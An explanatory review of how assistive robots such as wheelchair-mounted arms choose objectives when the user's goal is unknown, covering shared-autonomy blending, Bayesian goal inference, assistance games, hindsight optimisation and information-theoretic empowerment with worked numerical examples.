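# Objectives for assistive robots that serve unknown human goals

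## Assistive robots, hidden goals and what can be rewarded

An assistive robot helps a particular person do things. A typical example is an arm on a power wheelchair, which people who cannot use their own arms steer with a joystick to eat, drink or pick things up. Other kinds include wheelchairs that avoid obstacles, walkers that steady an older person, and wheeled machines that fetch and tidy. In *Physically Assistive Robots*, Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2023) reviewed 87 papers with user studies of such machines and found that the research concentrated on getting about, eating and housework. According to *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), many people get daily help from wheelchair-mounted arms such as the Kinova Jaco, though few robots that manipulate objects have gone into homes for repeated use.

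The designer of an assistive robot has to turn "help the person" into a number the robot can maximise. When the robot has no access to what the person wants, the designer could measure how often or how quickly the person completes the task the robot guessed, how much the person is now able to do, or how highly the person rates the help. These measures often rise together, but when they don't, a robot that does well on one can do badly on another.

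### Two settings

Research on the problem mostly uses two arrangements. In one, the shared workspace, the person and the robot act separately in the same place. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) studied a gift-wrapping task in which the person wraps one box while a robot arm stamps another, so the robot has to avoid the box the person is about to reach for. A household robot that lays the table while its owner cooks is another example. In both cases, the robot can observe the person and rearrange the surroundings, but it cannot control the person's movements.

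In shared autonomy there is one machine and both of them steer it. The person pushes a joystick, the computer works out a movement of its own, and the machine carries out some mixture of the two. A common recipe, which Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use for a tabletop arm, is a weighted average:

$$a = \alpha \, a_R + (1-\alpha)\, a_H$$

Here $a_H$ is the person's command, $a_R$ is the computer's, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the computer's share. Suppose the person commands the arm to move left at 10 centimetres a second and the computer commands it to move forward at the same speed. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the arm moves left at 9 centimetres a second and forward at 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the joystick would have no effect. Fu and colleagues never set $\alpha$ above 0.1, so that the person can always override the help.

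In shared autonomy, the robot receives the person's commands directly and can reduce their effect, whereas in a shared workspace it has to observe what the person does. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested one method of assistance in both settings, first with a simulated person hemmed in by blocks that only the robot could move, then with real people landing a simulated spacecraft with a computer copilot. Javdani and colleagues call both settings "shared autonomy", but Du and colleagues use the term only for joint control of a single machine. From here on, the term has this narrower meaning.

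### State, action, policy, goal and reward

For example, a woman with quadriplegia might be sitting at her kitchen table with a robot arm on her wheelchair and a mug of tea and a bowl of soup in front of her.

The *state* is everything that matters for what happens next. Here that means where the arm, mug and bowl are, and whether the gripper is holding anything. An *action* is what one agent does in one time step. Her action is a push on the joystick, and the arm's is a velocity plus a command to open or close the gripper. The next state depends on the present state, on both actions and partly on chance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) writes this as $P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$, the probability of reaching state $s'$ from state $s$ when the human does $a_h$ and the robot does $a_r$.

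A *policy* is a rule that says which action an agent takes in each state, possibly with some randomness. The woman's policy is $\pi_h(a_h \mid s, g)$, where $g$ is her goal. At the same table, she pushes left if she wants the tea and right if she wants the soup. The robot's policy is $\pi_r(a_r \mid s)$, and the difficulty arises because it does not depend on $g$. Many robots also keep a record of what the person has done so far and estimate $g$ from it, which is called goal inference.

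A *goal* is an outcome she wants to bring about. Formally, it is a set of states (all those in which the mug is at her lips) or a set of sequences of events (all those in which she has the tea before the soup). The *goal set* is the list of possible goals that the robot's designer allows for, here perhaps only "mug" and "bowl".

*Reward*, finally, is a number the robot receives at each step. Training searches for the policy that collects the most of it over time, and the total it maximises is the robot's *objective*. The usual total, which Du and colleagues use as well, is the expected value of

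$$\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)$$

where $R(s_t)$ is the reward in the state at time $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks rewards that come late. Say the robot gets a single reward of 1 when the mug reaches the woman's lips. With $\gamma = 0.9$, getting it there in five steps is worth 0.59 and in ten steps 0.35. With $\gamma = 1$ both are worth exactly 1. So a designer who picks a discount factor has already decided, perhaps without much thought, how far the robot should trade other things for speed.

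### Why the robot does not have the goal

A robot can sometimes learn its user's goal by asking. Nanavati and colleagues found in their review that users of feeding robots often want to choose the next bite themselves, so a robot that offers a choice of bites can learn the goal directly. But Javdani and colleagues point out that many goals lie on a continuum, such as exactly where to set an object down or how large to cut a piece of food. They also cite earlier work suggesting that collaboration suffers when people have to state their goals explicitly. Voice commands avoid the need for hand movement, but they may work poorly in a noisy room or when other people are present.

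So the robot often has to rely on the person's control signals, which carry little information. Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken (2023) explain in *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* that an arm can often move in six or more independent ways (its degrees of freedom), while a joystick offers two. The user therefore steers a couple of them at a time and switches modes to reach the rest. They also cite a study by Herlant and colleagues in which mode switching took up about 18% of task time, and in which three daily users of the Jaco arm said they had given up on elementary tasks such as eating and relied on caregivers instead. A user may have even fewer inputs than a joystick offers. In one past project that Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*, most participants had only one or two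 degrees of freedom with which to control an arm.

The survey *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) reports that the signals are also noisy and tiring to produce. A robot that tries to filter out the noise may discard commands the user meant. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) gives the example of a mobile robot whose controller predicts one destination while the user steers for another. If the controller filters out the user's command as noise, the user may end up somewhere they never meant to go, but if it passes every command through, the user gets no relief from the noise or the effort.

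Goals change while the robot is working, so better sensors would not solve the problem. Once someone has opened the oven, for example, their likely next goals are different. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, account for this by modelling a household in which a goal's value depends on both the visible state and a hidden one, which covers hunger, fatigue and outside events such as the presence of other people. A cooked meal is worth more to someone hungry, but the robot can observe only the kitchen, not the hunger. Patel and Chernova call a robot "unprompted" only in the hardest case, when it receives neither the goal nor a description of how the person goes about reaching it.

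Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* that users will inevitably want to do things outside the robot's repertoire. Helping with the wrong goal is then a bigger problem than failing to help. In their tests on a simulated Jaco arm, a standard blending method took control and moved toward a listed goal because the route to the user's real, unlisted goal passed close to it, and the user had to work against the robot. A real example of a goal that designers would be unlikely to list comes from Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, who set up a mobile robot in the home of a man who wanted to play with his granddaughter. She had barely acknowledged him until then, but after three play sessions with the robot, he had a relationship with her.

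Researchers deal with the listing problem in different ways. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) doesn't address it and assumes a finite set of goals that includes the right one. Fu and colleagues have a large language model propose new candidate goals as the scene changes, and hand full control back to the person when none of them fits. The robot in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) forms no belief about anyone's actual goal. Its objective is based on what people could achieve across all their possible goals, so it still needs a set of those goals, along with a model of how a person would act on each.

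### What the robot maximises, what researchers measure, what the user says

People discussing whether a robot helps tend to confuse three quantities. The objective is what training maximises. An evaluation metric is what researchers use to judge the robot afterwards, whether or not it was also used in training. The third is the user's own report, which researchers usually collect with a questionnaire.

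The spacecraft experiment of Du and colleagues clearly separates the objective, the metric and the participants' own report. The copilot's objective was a reward for landing in the right spot plus a small bonus for states from which the craft could still reach widely spread positions. The bonus is a proxy for empowerment, a measure of a person's influence over what happens next, and takes less computation. The metric was the share of successful landings. Twenty people each flew with two copilots, one trained with the bonus and one without, and landed successfully 33% of the time with the first and 17% with the second. They also answered questions on a seven-point scale. Agreement that the copilot made parts of the task easier averaged 6.4 with the bonus and 5.55 without, a statistically significant difference. Their sense of having enough control averaged 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without,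 but this difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions.

In that study the metric and the reports moved in the same direction, but the objective need not move with them. When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which keeps positions within reach but doesn't land the craft.

Users' opinions of assistance can also differ from its measured effects. The twelve people in Fu and colleagues' study succeeded about as often, and about as fast, with the assistance as with a plain joystick. Yet eleven of the twelve preferred the assistance, quite possibly because they spent less of that time working the joystick. Conversely, Kronhardt and colleagues cite a comparison by Kim and colleagues in which an autonomous arm reduced users' effort but left their satisfaction about the same.

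A metric also depends on how researchers model the person. Patel and Chernova score a robot by how much it adds to the value of the goals people complete, minus any effort it adds, compared with what would have happened without it. Earlier household robots had done well in tests with recorded or fixed human behaviour. When Patel and Chernova tested them with a simulated person who adapts to the robot, they performed far worse, and some made more work than they saved. This is good evidence that the choice of metric can change whether a robot is judged helpful, but weak evidence about how real households would respond, because the simulated person was a language model.

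Nanavati and colleagues ask researchers to justify, in each case, why a metric such as accuracy or efficiency matches what users want, since studies have found that it sometimes does not. Self-reports have biases too, and they have to come from the people the robots are meant to help. Half of the 87 papers in the review involved no participants with disabilities.

### The blocked corridor

Du and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with the example of a person trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could move the objects so the person can get through on their own, or it could pick the person up and carry them. They say either may be appropriate, depending on the context. They do not discuss a third option, in which the robot waits until the person asks for something or shows more clearly what they want.

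A robot that earns reward for *success* at its guessed goal, the far end of the hallway, has no reason to prefer carrying the person to clearing the boxes, since both get the person there. Waiting earns nothing unless the person finds another way or asks for help. If the guess is wrong and the person came to fetch something from one of the boxes, carrying them past it is a failure, even if the robot does it smoothly.

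*Speed* breaks the tie, but whether it favors carrying or clearing depends on how many trips the robot counts. Suppose carrying takes one minute per trip, while clearing takes four minutes once, after which each trip takes the person half a minute. For a single trip, carrying is much faster. Over $n$ trips, carrying takes $n$ minutes and clearing takes $4 + n/2$, so the two are equal at eight trips and clearing is faster beyond that. Waiting seems only to lose time, except when it keeps the robot from making a hasty mistake.

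The robot could instead be rewarded for the person's *ability*, meaning their chance of attaining each of many possible goals if they pursued it. Clearing the boxes then earns a high reward because it opens up everything beyond them, and the robot doesn't need to guess which of those things the person wants. Carrying the person once, to one place, earns much less. But a robot that would reliably carry them anywhere on request might leave them just as able to get around as an open hallway would, as long as the robot works and the person can communicate the request. It is an open question whether that kind of ability should count the same. Waiting adds nothing to what the person can do, though it is better than blocking another door with the boxes.

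*Satisfaction* depends on the person being helped. Someone exhausted may welcome the help, while someone who has spent years depending on caregivers may hate it. According to Kronhardt and colleagues, Kim and colleagues suggest that people with motor impairments experience an autonomous robot as another outside agent to rely on. A person who feels that way might give the best rating to a robot that waits for instructions, even if it is the slowest at getting them down the hallway. The person also gives the rating only after the robot has acted, so a robot meant to maximise it has to predict it from what this person or others said about earlier help.

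## Task success and speed under a guessed goal

A common way to build an assistive robot is to have it estimate the person's goal and then reward it for reaching that goal, or for reaching it quickly. Write $b(g)$ for the probability the robot gives to goal $g$. A robot rewarded for success maximises

$$\sum_g b(g)\,\Pr(\text{the pair reaches } g)$$

and a robot rewarded for speed minimises

$$\sum_g b(g)\,\mathbb{E}[T_g]$$

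where $T_g$ is the time it takes to reach $g$. In experiments the two tend to run together, because researchers set a time limit and count anything slower as a failure. Fu and colleagues, for instance, allowed 90 seconds per task.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalized the problem as what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, $R(s, a_h, a_r; \theta)$, where $\theta$ specifies what the person wants. The initial state and $\theta$ are drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees $\theta$. At each step, both observe the state, act, and see each other's action. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes expected reward. The reward can be as simple as task success. In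 a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), both players receive a reward of 1 if they make the recipe the person had in mind.

Since the reward is shared, the person has a reason to show the robot what she wants, even if that means giving up some reward at first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.52$, two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1.00, so she would make two paperclips if she ignored the robot. But the robot would then learn only that $\theta$ is above 0.5. If all values from 0 to 1 were equally likely beforehand, its best estimate would be 0.75, and it would make 90 paperclips,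 worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.04 on the items she makes and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

Earlier models with a hidden goal represented the person as part of the environment, so they could not include this kind of teaching.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about $\theta$, which makes the game easier to solve than most games with private information, though still hard. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) report in *AssistanceZero* that earlier work had handled fewer than 20 possible goals. They trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, with over $10^{400}$ possible goals. Both players received a reward of 1 for each correct block and −1 for each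 incorrect block.

A standard training algorithm, PPO, produced an assistant that built essentially none of the house. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. With the help of an assistant trained this way, a simulated builder completed 79.8% of the house in 158 actions, compared with 70.8% in 200 actions when building alone. The assistant had trained with the same simulated builder, so this result overstates how helpful it is. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help, which is better evidence.

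*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds, with a possibly different goal $\theta$ in each. It gives the first computationally efficient learning methods guaranteed to approach at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the reward the best fixed pair of policies would have collected. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. The guarantee requires that the sequence of goals doesn't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, so it doesn't cover someone who decides what to cook after seeing what the robot put on the counter.

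### Inferring the goal from a push on the joystick

Suppose the woman with the wheelchair-mounted arm has a mug of tea and a glass of water on the table, each 10 steps from the gripper. The path to either one goes straight ahead for six steps, then four steps left to the mug or four steps right to the glass. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that she wants the mug and 0.5 that she wants the glass.

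When she pushes the joystick, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(g) = \frac{P(u \mid x, g)\, b(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u \mid x, g')\, b(g')}$$

Here $u$ is her push, $x$ is the position of the arm, and $P(u \mid x, g)$ is how likely she would be to push that way if she wanted $g$. This last quantity has to come from a model of the person. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, used one in which the probability of an input falls exponentially with its cost. Let each step cost 1. If she wants the mug and pushes left at the fork, the total from there is four steps. If she pushes right, it is six, because she has to come back. So a push to the right is $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ times as likely as a push to the left, which works out at 0.12 against 0.88. For the glass the numbers are reversed. She pushes left, and the belief in the mug becomes

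$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.5}{0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.5} = 0.88$$

On the first six steps, though, she would push forward no matter which cup she wanted. Those pushes are equally likely under both goals, so they leave the belief at exactly 0.5.

Fu and colleagues use a model that takes less computation. They compare the direction of the person's input with the direction the robot would move for each goal, and set the likelihood proportional to $\exp[\beta(\cos\phi + 1)]$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the two and $\beta$ controls how fast the belief changes. At the fork, the cosine is 1 for the mug and −1 for the glass. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihood ratio is again $e^2$, and the probability of the mug is again 0.88. They also cap the belief in each goal at 0.95 to keep the robot from becoming overconfident.

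A robot that shares control of the arm can mistakenly count its own movements as evidence of the person's goal. If it nudges the arm left, toward the mug, and then infers the goal from the arm's new position, it assigns a higher probability to the mug even though the person did nothing. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell avoid this by counting only the person's inputs as evidence.

### Waiting for confidence, or helping with every goal

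Many systems use a predict-then-act scheme, in which the robot predicts one goal and helps only once the prediction is confident enough. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline as inferring the goal, deciding what the robot would do for that goal, then blending the robot's command with the user's. In Dragan and Srinivasa's 2013 formulation of policy blending, the robot's share of control depends on its confidence. Suppose the robot starts helping when its confidence is above 0.8. At the table it does nothing for the first six steps, because its belief can't change from 0.5. When she pushes left at the fork, the belief rises to 0.88 and the robot helps with the remaining three steps, so she has made seven of the ten pushes herself.

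Javdani and colleagues instead have the robot choose the action with the lowest expected cost-to-go, meaning the expected total cost from now until the person reaches her goal:

$$Q(b, u, a) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x, u, a)$$

$Q_g$ is the cost-to-go if the goal is $g$, the person has just made input $u$ and the robot does $a$. Before she touches the joystick, a step forward leaves a total of 10 for either cup, while a pause makes it 11. So the robot moves forward at once, without knowing which cup she wants. At the fork, a step to the left gives $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 6 = 5$, and a step to the right or a pause also gives 5, so the robot has no reason to favour either cup until she pushes. After one push to the left, it carries on to the mug, so she makes one push instead of seven.

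Blending has another weakness, regardless of confidence, because the robot averages the two commands without checking where the average leads. If the user steers left around a vase and the robot steers right, an equal mix of the two runs into the vase. A method that chooses the robot's action after seeing the user's can account for the combined motion.

In Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment, able-bodied participants used a joystick to line up a fork on a robot arm with one of three bites of food. The predict-then-act method helped only 31% of the time and took an average of 29.4 seconds to first reach its confidence threshold. With the other method, people finished in an average of 18.5 seconds. They also succeeded significantly more often, and 8 of the 22 never had to switch joystick modes. The predict-then-act method measured confidence by how close the fork was to the nearest bite,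 and with a better measure it might have started helping sooner. But the slow part was turning the fork to point down, which came first and was the same for every bite. Even a better predictor would have had little evidence of which bite the person wanted, just as on the first six steps to the cups.

### Why such a robot never asks

Exact planning would have to consider everything the robot might learn later and how it would respond, which is generally intractable when positions and movements are continuous. Javdani and colleagues use a shortcut called hindsight optimisation, or QMDP. The robot evaluates each action as though it will find out the goal right after the next step. In symbols, it replaces the true cost of acting under uncertainty, $V^*(b)$, with

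$$V^{HS}(b) = \sum_g b(g)\, V_g(x)$$

where $V_g(x)$ is the lowest cost-to-go when the goal is known to be $g$. This is never more than the true cost, since knowing the goal can't hurt. It is also quick to compute, and the robot could update its help 50 times a second.

The drawback is that the hindsight calculation gives information no value, because it assumes the robot will learn the goal anyway. In the fork example, suppose the woman is tired and has let go of the joystick. The robot could ask which cup she wants, which takes as long as two steps, so asking and then fetching takes $2 + 4 = 6$ steps. If the robot picks a cup without asking and discovers its mistake only on arrival, it needs 4 steps when right and 12 when wrong, or 8 on average, so it should ask. But the hindsight calculation gives 5 steps for moving toward either cup and 6 for asking, so the robot never asks. It may even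 move back and forth between the cups, because every position between them has the same expected number of remaining steps.

Javdani and colleagues accept this limitation because the person is always steering and so supplies the information anyway. They add that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as something to query. This reasoning seems right for someone with a working joystick and the energy to use it. It applies less well to people who can produce only a few slow, tiring signals, and they are often the ones who need the arm most. In an exact solution to the assistance game, the robot would ask whenever the answer was worth the delay.

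### Three assumptions that can fail

*The true goal is in the goal set.* Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, even when the true goal is not one of them. If the woman pushes left because she wants an unlisted napkin beyond the mug, the robot assigns an 88% probability to tea. Zurek and colleagues' simulated arm made this mistake when it took over and headed for a listed goal near the real one. The feeding study showed a smaller version of it. When the camera had located a bite slightly wrongly, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it. Fully autonomous control used the same faulty coordinates, and the user had no way to correct the error.

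The robot's confidence in a goal is justified only if its model of the person is right. Suppose a tremor sends 40% of the woman's pushes the wrong way, but the robot assumes 12%. After two pushes to the left, the probability that she wants the mug is 0.69, but the robot calculates 0.98. The model can also be wrong about how the person responds to assistance. Javdani and colleagues assume that users act as if there were no assistance, but in their grasping experiment some users let the robot do most of the work and made only small corrections, while others kept pushing against it.

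One problem is that users usually can't tell what goal the robot has inferred, which Chen and colleagues say often makes tasks take longer. Their solution is to let users feel the robot's guess through the arm's movement. While confidence is low, the arm resists least in the direction the robot expects and most in the opposite direction. Above a confidence threshold, it actively pulls toward the expected goal. In their user studies, this improved task performance over both plain teleoperation and ordinary shared autonomy. The idea is sensible, but a robot confident in the wrong goal would pull even less in the direction the user wants than before.

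A robot can complete a task quickly and still not do what the user wanted. In the feeding study, the fully autonomous robot was the fastest, but it chose the bite itself. One participant called it the fastest and easiest but complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted."

In the gift-wrapping experiment, too, the robot that ignored what the person wanted was the fastest. It stamped the boxes in a fixed random order and had an average total time of 58.6 seconds, compared with 60.6 for the predict-then-act robot and 65.9 for the hindsight robot, which was slower largely because it kept replanning. But the hindsight robot was the only one that never came within 8 centimetres of the person, which the researchers counted as a collision, and people spent 0.46 seconds waiting with it, against 1.62 with the fixed sequence. A designer who optimised completion time alone would therefore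 have chosen the robot that ignored the person in both experiments.

The hindsight method was faster than blending in both joystick experiments, but which one participants preferred depended on the task. Neither objective rewards the robot for what the person can do after the task is over, or for letting her do part of it herself when she wants to.

### Letting the goal set grow

Recent systems mostly address the first assumption. Fu and colleagues represent the possible goals as particles in a particle filter, a standard method for tracking something hidden by keeping a set of guesses and reweighting them as evidence comes in. Each guess is an action and an object, such as "open the oven". A large language model generates the guesses from a description of the scene and a history of goals already completed or rejected.

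The system asks the model many times in parallel and groups the answers that mean the same thing. It stops when

$$1 - \frac{f_1}{n} \ge 0.95$$

where $n$ is the number of answers so far and $f_1$ is the number of goals that have come up exactly once. With 40 answers, for example, at most two goals may be one-offs, and the system discards those. A cluttered kitchen therefore gets a longer list than a table with one cup on it. Goals that came up more often start with more weight, and the person's joystick inputs then update the weights by the cosine rule. The robot adds its small share of control only when one goal passes 0.8. If her input points away from what the robot would do for every goal on the list, the robot stops helping, and the mismatch informs the next round of guesses.

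Fu and colleagues compared their system with two alternatives besides the plain joystick. CASPER also guesses the goal with a foundation model (a large general-purpose model), but then carries out the whole skill by itself. SAPS blends joystick input with a pretrained robot policy, and users told it the goal out loud. On tasks for which the robot already had suitable skills, Fu and colleagues' system succeeded more often and finished sooner than both alternatives. It also predicted the goal correctly more often than CASPER and spent more time assisting for each second of inference. CASPER lost time because it often started on the wrong task and users had to override it. SAPS did worse than Fu and colleagues' system even though users had told it the goal, so knowing the goal was clearly not enough.

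On tasks for which the robot had no skills, users had to steer through the whole first attempt themselves, and the language model wrote new skills from recordings of their steering. Success reached 100% by the third attempt, compared with roughly 67% for SAPS. That comparison is not quite fair, because only Fu and colleagues' system got three attempts and the users were practising too. Compared with the plain joystick, the only measured gain was that users spent less time steering.

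The robot can also ask the person what she wants. In *PARAssist* (2026), the robot uses the person's conversations and past activities to turn an ambiguous request into a list of candidate tasks, and she picks one. She has to make this extra choice, but the robot no longer has to act on its best guess.

In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the user speaks a command and the reaching is done by a pretrained model that turns camera images and language into movements. Such models tend to fail just before the gripper closes or opens, so at that point the system gives the user control of the gripper and lets her guide the arm's final movements with a joystick. Users had seven minutes to rearrange a table to match a picture. They succeeded significantly more often than the pretrained model did when it worked from spoken commands alone, and they reported less mental and physical effort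 than with a plain joystick. A reward based only on success or speed would not count that reduction in effort.

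## Empowerment: the human's influence over future states

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much a person's actions could affect what happens next. A robot can calculate it from a model of how the surroundings respond to those actions, without the belief about what the person wants that it would need if it were rewarded for success or speed. The definition comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study how much information can be sent over an unreliable line.

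### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a random quantity is:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely rooms has 2 bits, and an outcome known in advance has 0 bits.

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

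where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows $X$. Let $X$ be the direction in which the woman at the kitchen table pushes her joystick and $Y$ the direction in which the arm moves. If she pushes left and right equally often and the arm always follows, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the cable has come loose and the arm doesn't respond, it is 0. But it is also 0 if the joystick works perfectly and she only ever pushes left, because then there is no uncertainty about $Y$ to reduce.

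*Channel capacity* removes this dependence on her habits. A channel is a rule $p(y \mid x)$ that gives the probability of each output for each input, and its capacity is the largest mutual information that any pattern of inputs could produce:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The working joystick has a capacity of 1 bit, however she happens to use it.

### The definition of empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treated the world as a channel, with an agent's actions going in and later states coming out. The agent's empowerment in state $s$ is the capacity of that channel:

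$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s)$$

Here $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the agent's next $n$ actions and $S_n$ is the state that follows them. Klyubin and his co-authors wanted a single measure underlying drives that look unrelated, such as a bacterium's search for sugar, a chimpanzee's for status and a person's for money. Sugar, status and money each bring more options. Othello players had already found that having more moves available is usually an advantage. But counting moves is too crude in general, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions.

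The maximum in the formula is used only to score a state, not to predict what the agent will do. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate this with an agent that maximises its own empowerment near a cliff. The agent might stand near the edge, where it has the option of jumping, but it wouldn't jump, because it could do very little at the bottom. If its footing were unreliable, it would stay back from the edge.

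Klyubin and colleagues measured how an agent's actions affect what it senses, not how they affect the world as a whole. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive any result, that control doesn't count toward your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can observe it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) therefore describe empowerment as a measure of both control and the ability to sense it. The designer of an assistive robot has to decide what to include in the robot's model of the person. If the model of the woman covers only her position, the robot will protect her ability to move around. If it also covers what she can see, the robot has a reason not to park in front of her window. Empowerment needs no list of goals, but the designer makes some of the same decisions when choosing which states count as different.

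### Doors and an unreliable joystick

Suppose a woman in a power wheelchair is in a bedroom with four closed doors. The state is which room she is in, the chair always goes where she steers it, and the horizon $n$ is one step. With every door closed, all her actions leave her in the bedroom, so there is only one possible end state and her empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

Suppose a robot opens the kitchen door for a person, who can now end up in either of two rooms. Her empowerment is 1 bit. Opening the bathroom door as well gives her three rooms and 1.58 bits, and opening the study door gives her four rooms and 2 bits. The calculation is simple because her actions completely determine where she ends up. $H(S_n \mid A)$ is therefore zero, and her empowerment is the maximum entropy of the end state, which occurs when she picks all the rooms equally often.

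The fourth door also leads to the kitchen. Opening it gives her another action but no new place to go, so her empowerment stays at 2 bits. Du and colleagues illustrate the same point with a robot that operates four doors. Opening all of them is no better than opening two, because one of the others is too small for the person and the last leads somewhere she can already reach.

Noise reduces empowerment even when the number of reachable states stays the same. Suppose she has two actions, left and right, and two rooms to go to, but the chair takes her to the wrong one 10% of the time. The best pattern of actions is to choose each half the time, so the entropy of the end state is 1 bit. Someone who knows which way she steered is still uncertain by

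$$H(S_n \mid A) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47$$

so her empowerment is about $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. With a 50% error rate, it would be 0. With a 90% error rate, it would be 0.53 again, because a chair that nearly always does the opposite is as informative as one that nearly always obeys. She would just have to learn to steer the other way.

### The horizon, and acting without looking

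For discrete problems, the horizon is the main number a designer has to set, and it can change which action looks helpful. Suppose a person in the bedroom can reach the garden in two steps, through the kitchen, and the robot could open a door that leads there directly. At a horizon of one step, opening the door adds the garden to her possible end states. At two steps it adds nothing, since she can already get there. A robot rewarded for speed would still open the door, because it halves the trip.

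Salge and Polani regard the horizon as a critical limitation. A robot that looks a few seconds ahead might stop someone falling into a pit, but it can't account for present restrictions that benefit a person later. They compare such restrictions to environmental laws. The robot would also assign no value to physiotherapy that leaves a person tired today but more mobile next month. The formula allows a longer horizon, but the calculation grows very quickly. Someone with five possible actions has 125 three-step sequences and nearly ten million ten-step ones.

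The formula also assumes *open-loop* action, in which the person fixes the whole sequence in advance and doesn't react to anything along the way. People don't behave like this. Suppose a faulty joystick is equally likely to be normal or reversed, and a light comes on briefly to show which. If the woman has to choose her push before seeing the light, her choice doesn't affect the odds of where the arm ends up, so her open-loop empowerment over its final position is 0 bits. If she can look first, she can send the arm to whichever side she wants, so her empowerment is 1 bit.

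*Closed-loop* empowerment allows each action to depend on everything that has happened so far. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* defines it with directed information, a version of mutual information that runs from actions to later states:

$$\max \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\, S_t \mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1})$$

Each term measures how much information the actions so far give about the next state, beyond what the earlier states already give. This version is never smaller than the open-loop one. It also counts whole paths, not just end states, so the shortcut to the garden would increase it even at two steps, because going straight there is a different path from going through the kitchen.

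### From the robot's empowerment to the person's

Researchers first used empowerment to motivate a single agent. A controller that maximises its own empowerment will balance a pendulum or steady a bicycle without a reward for doing so, because it has the most influence over future states from the balanced position. A broken robot has no empowerment, so the same objective leads a robot to avoid situations that might destroy it.

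A robot that acts to maintain its own empowerment is not obviously a good assistant. People are unpredictable, which lowers the robot's control over what it senses, so the robot tends to keep its distance from them. In one experiment that Salge and Polani describe, a physical robot instructed to follow a person while maintaining its own empowerment avoided a narrow passage between them.

Salge and Polani proposed that the robot should also maximise the empowerment of the person. They combined three quantities, each roughly matched to one of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics:

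| Quantity | Actions of | Effects sensed by | Rough counterpart in Asimov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | the person | the person | don't harm people or let them come to harm |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | the person | the robot | obey orders |
| Robot empowerment | the robot | the robot | protect yourself |

Human empowerment was tested in a simulation where a laser beam stopped a person from going further. The beam didn't hurt the robot, and the robot's body could block it. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam and let them pass, and low when the robot stood right beside them and got in the way. Blocking the beam increased the person's empowerment only when they were close enough to walk through. Nobody had told the robot that the person wanted to get past.

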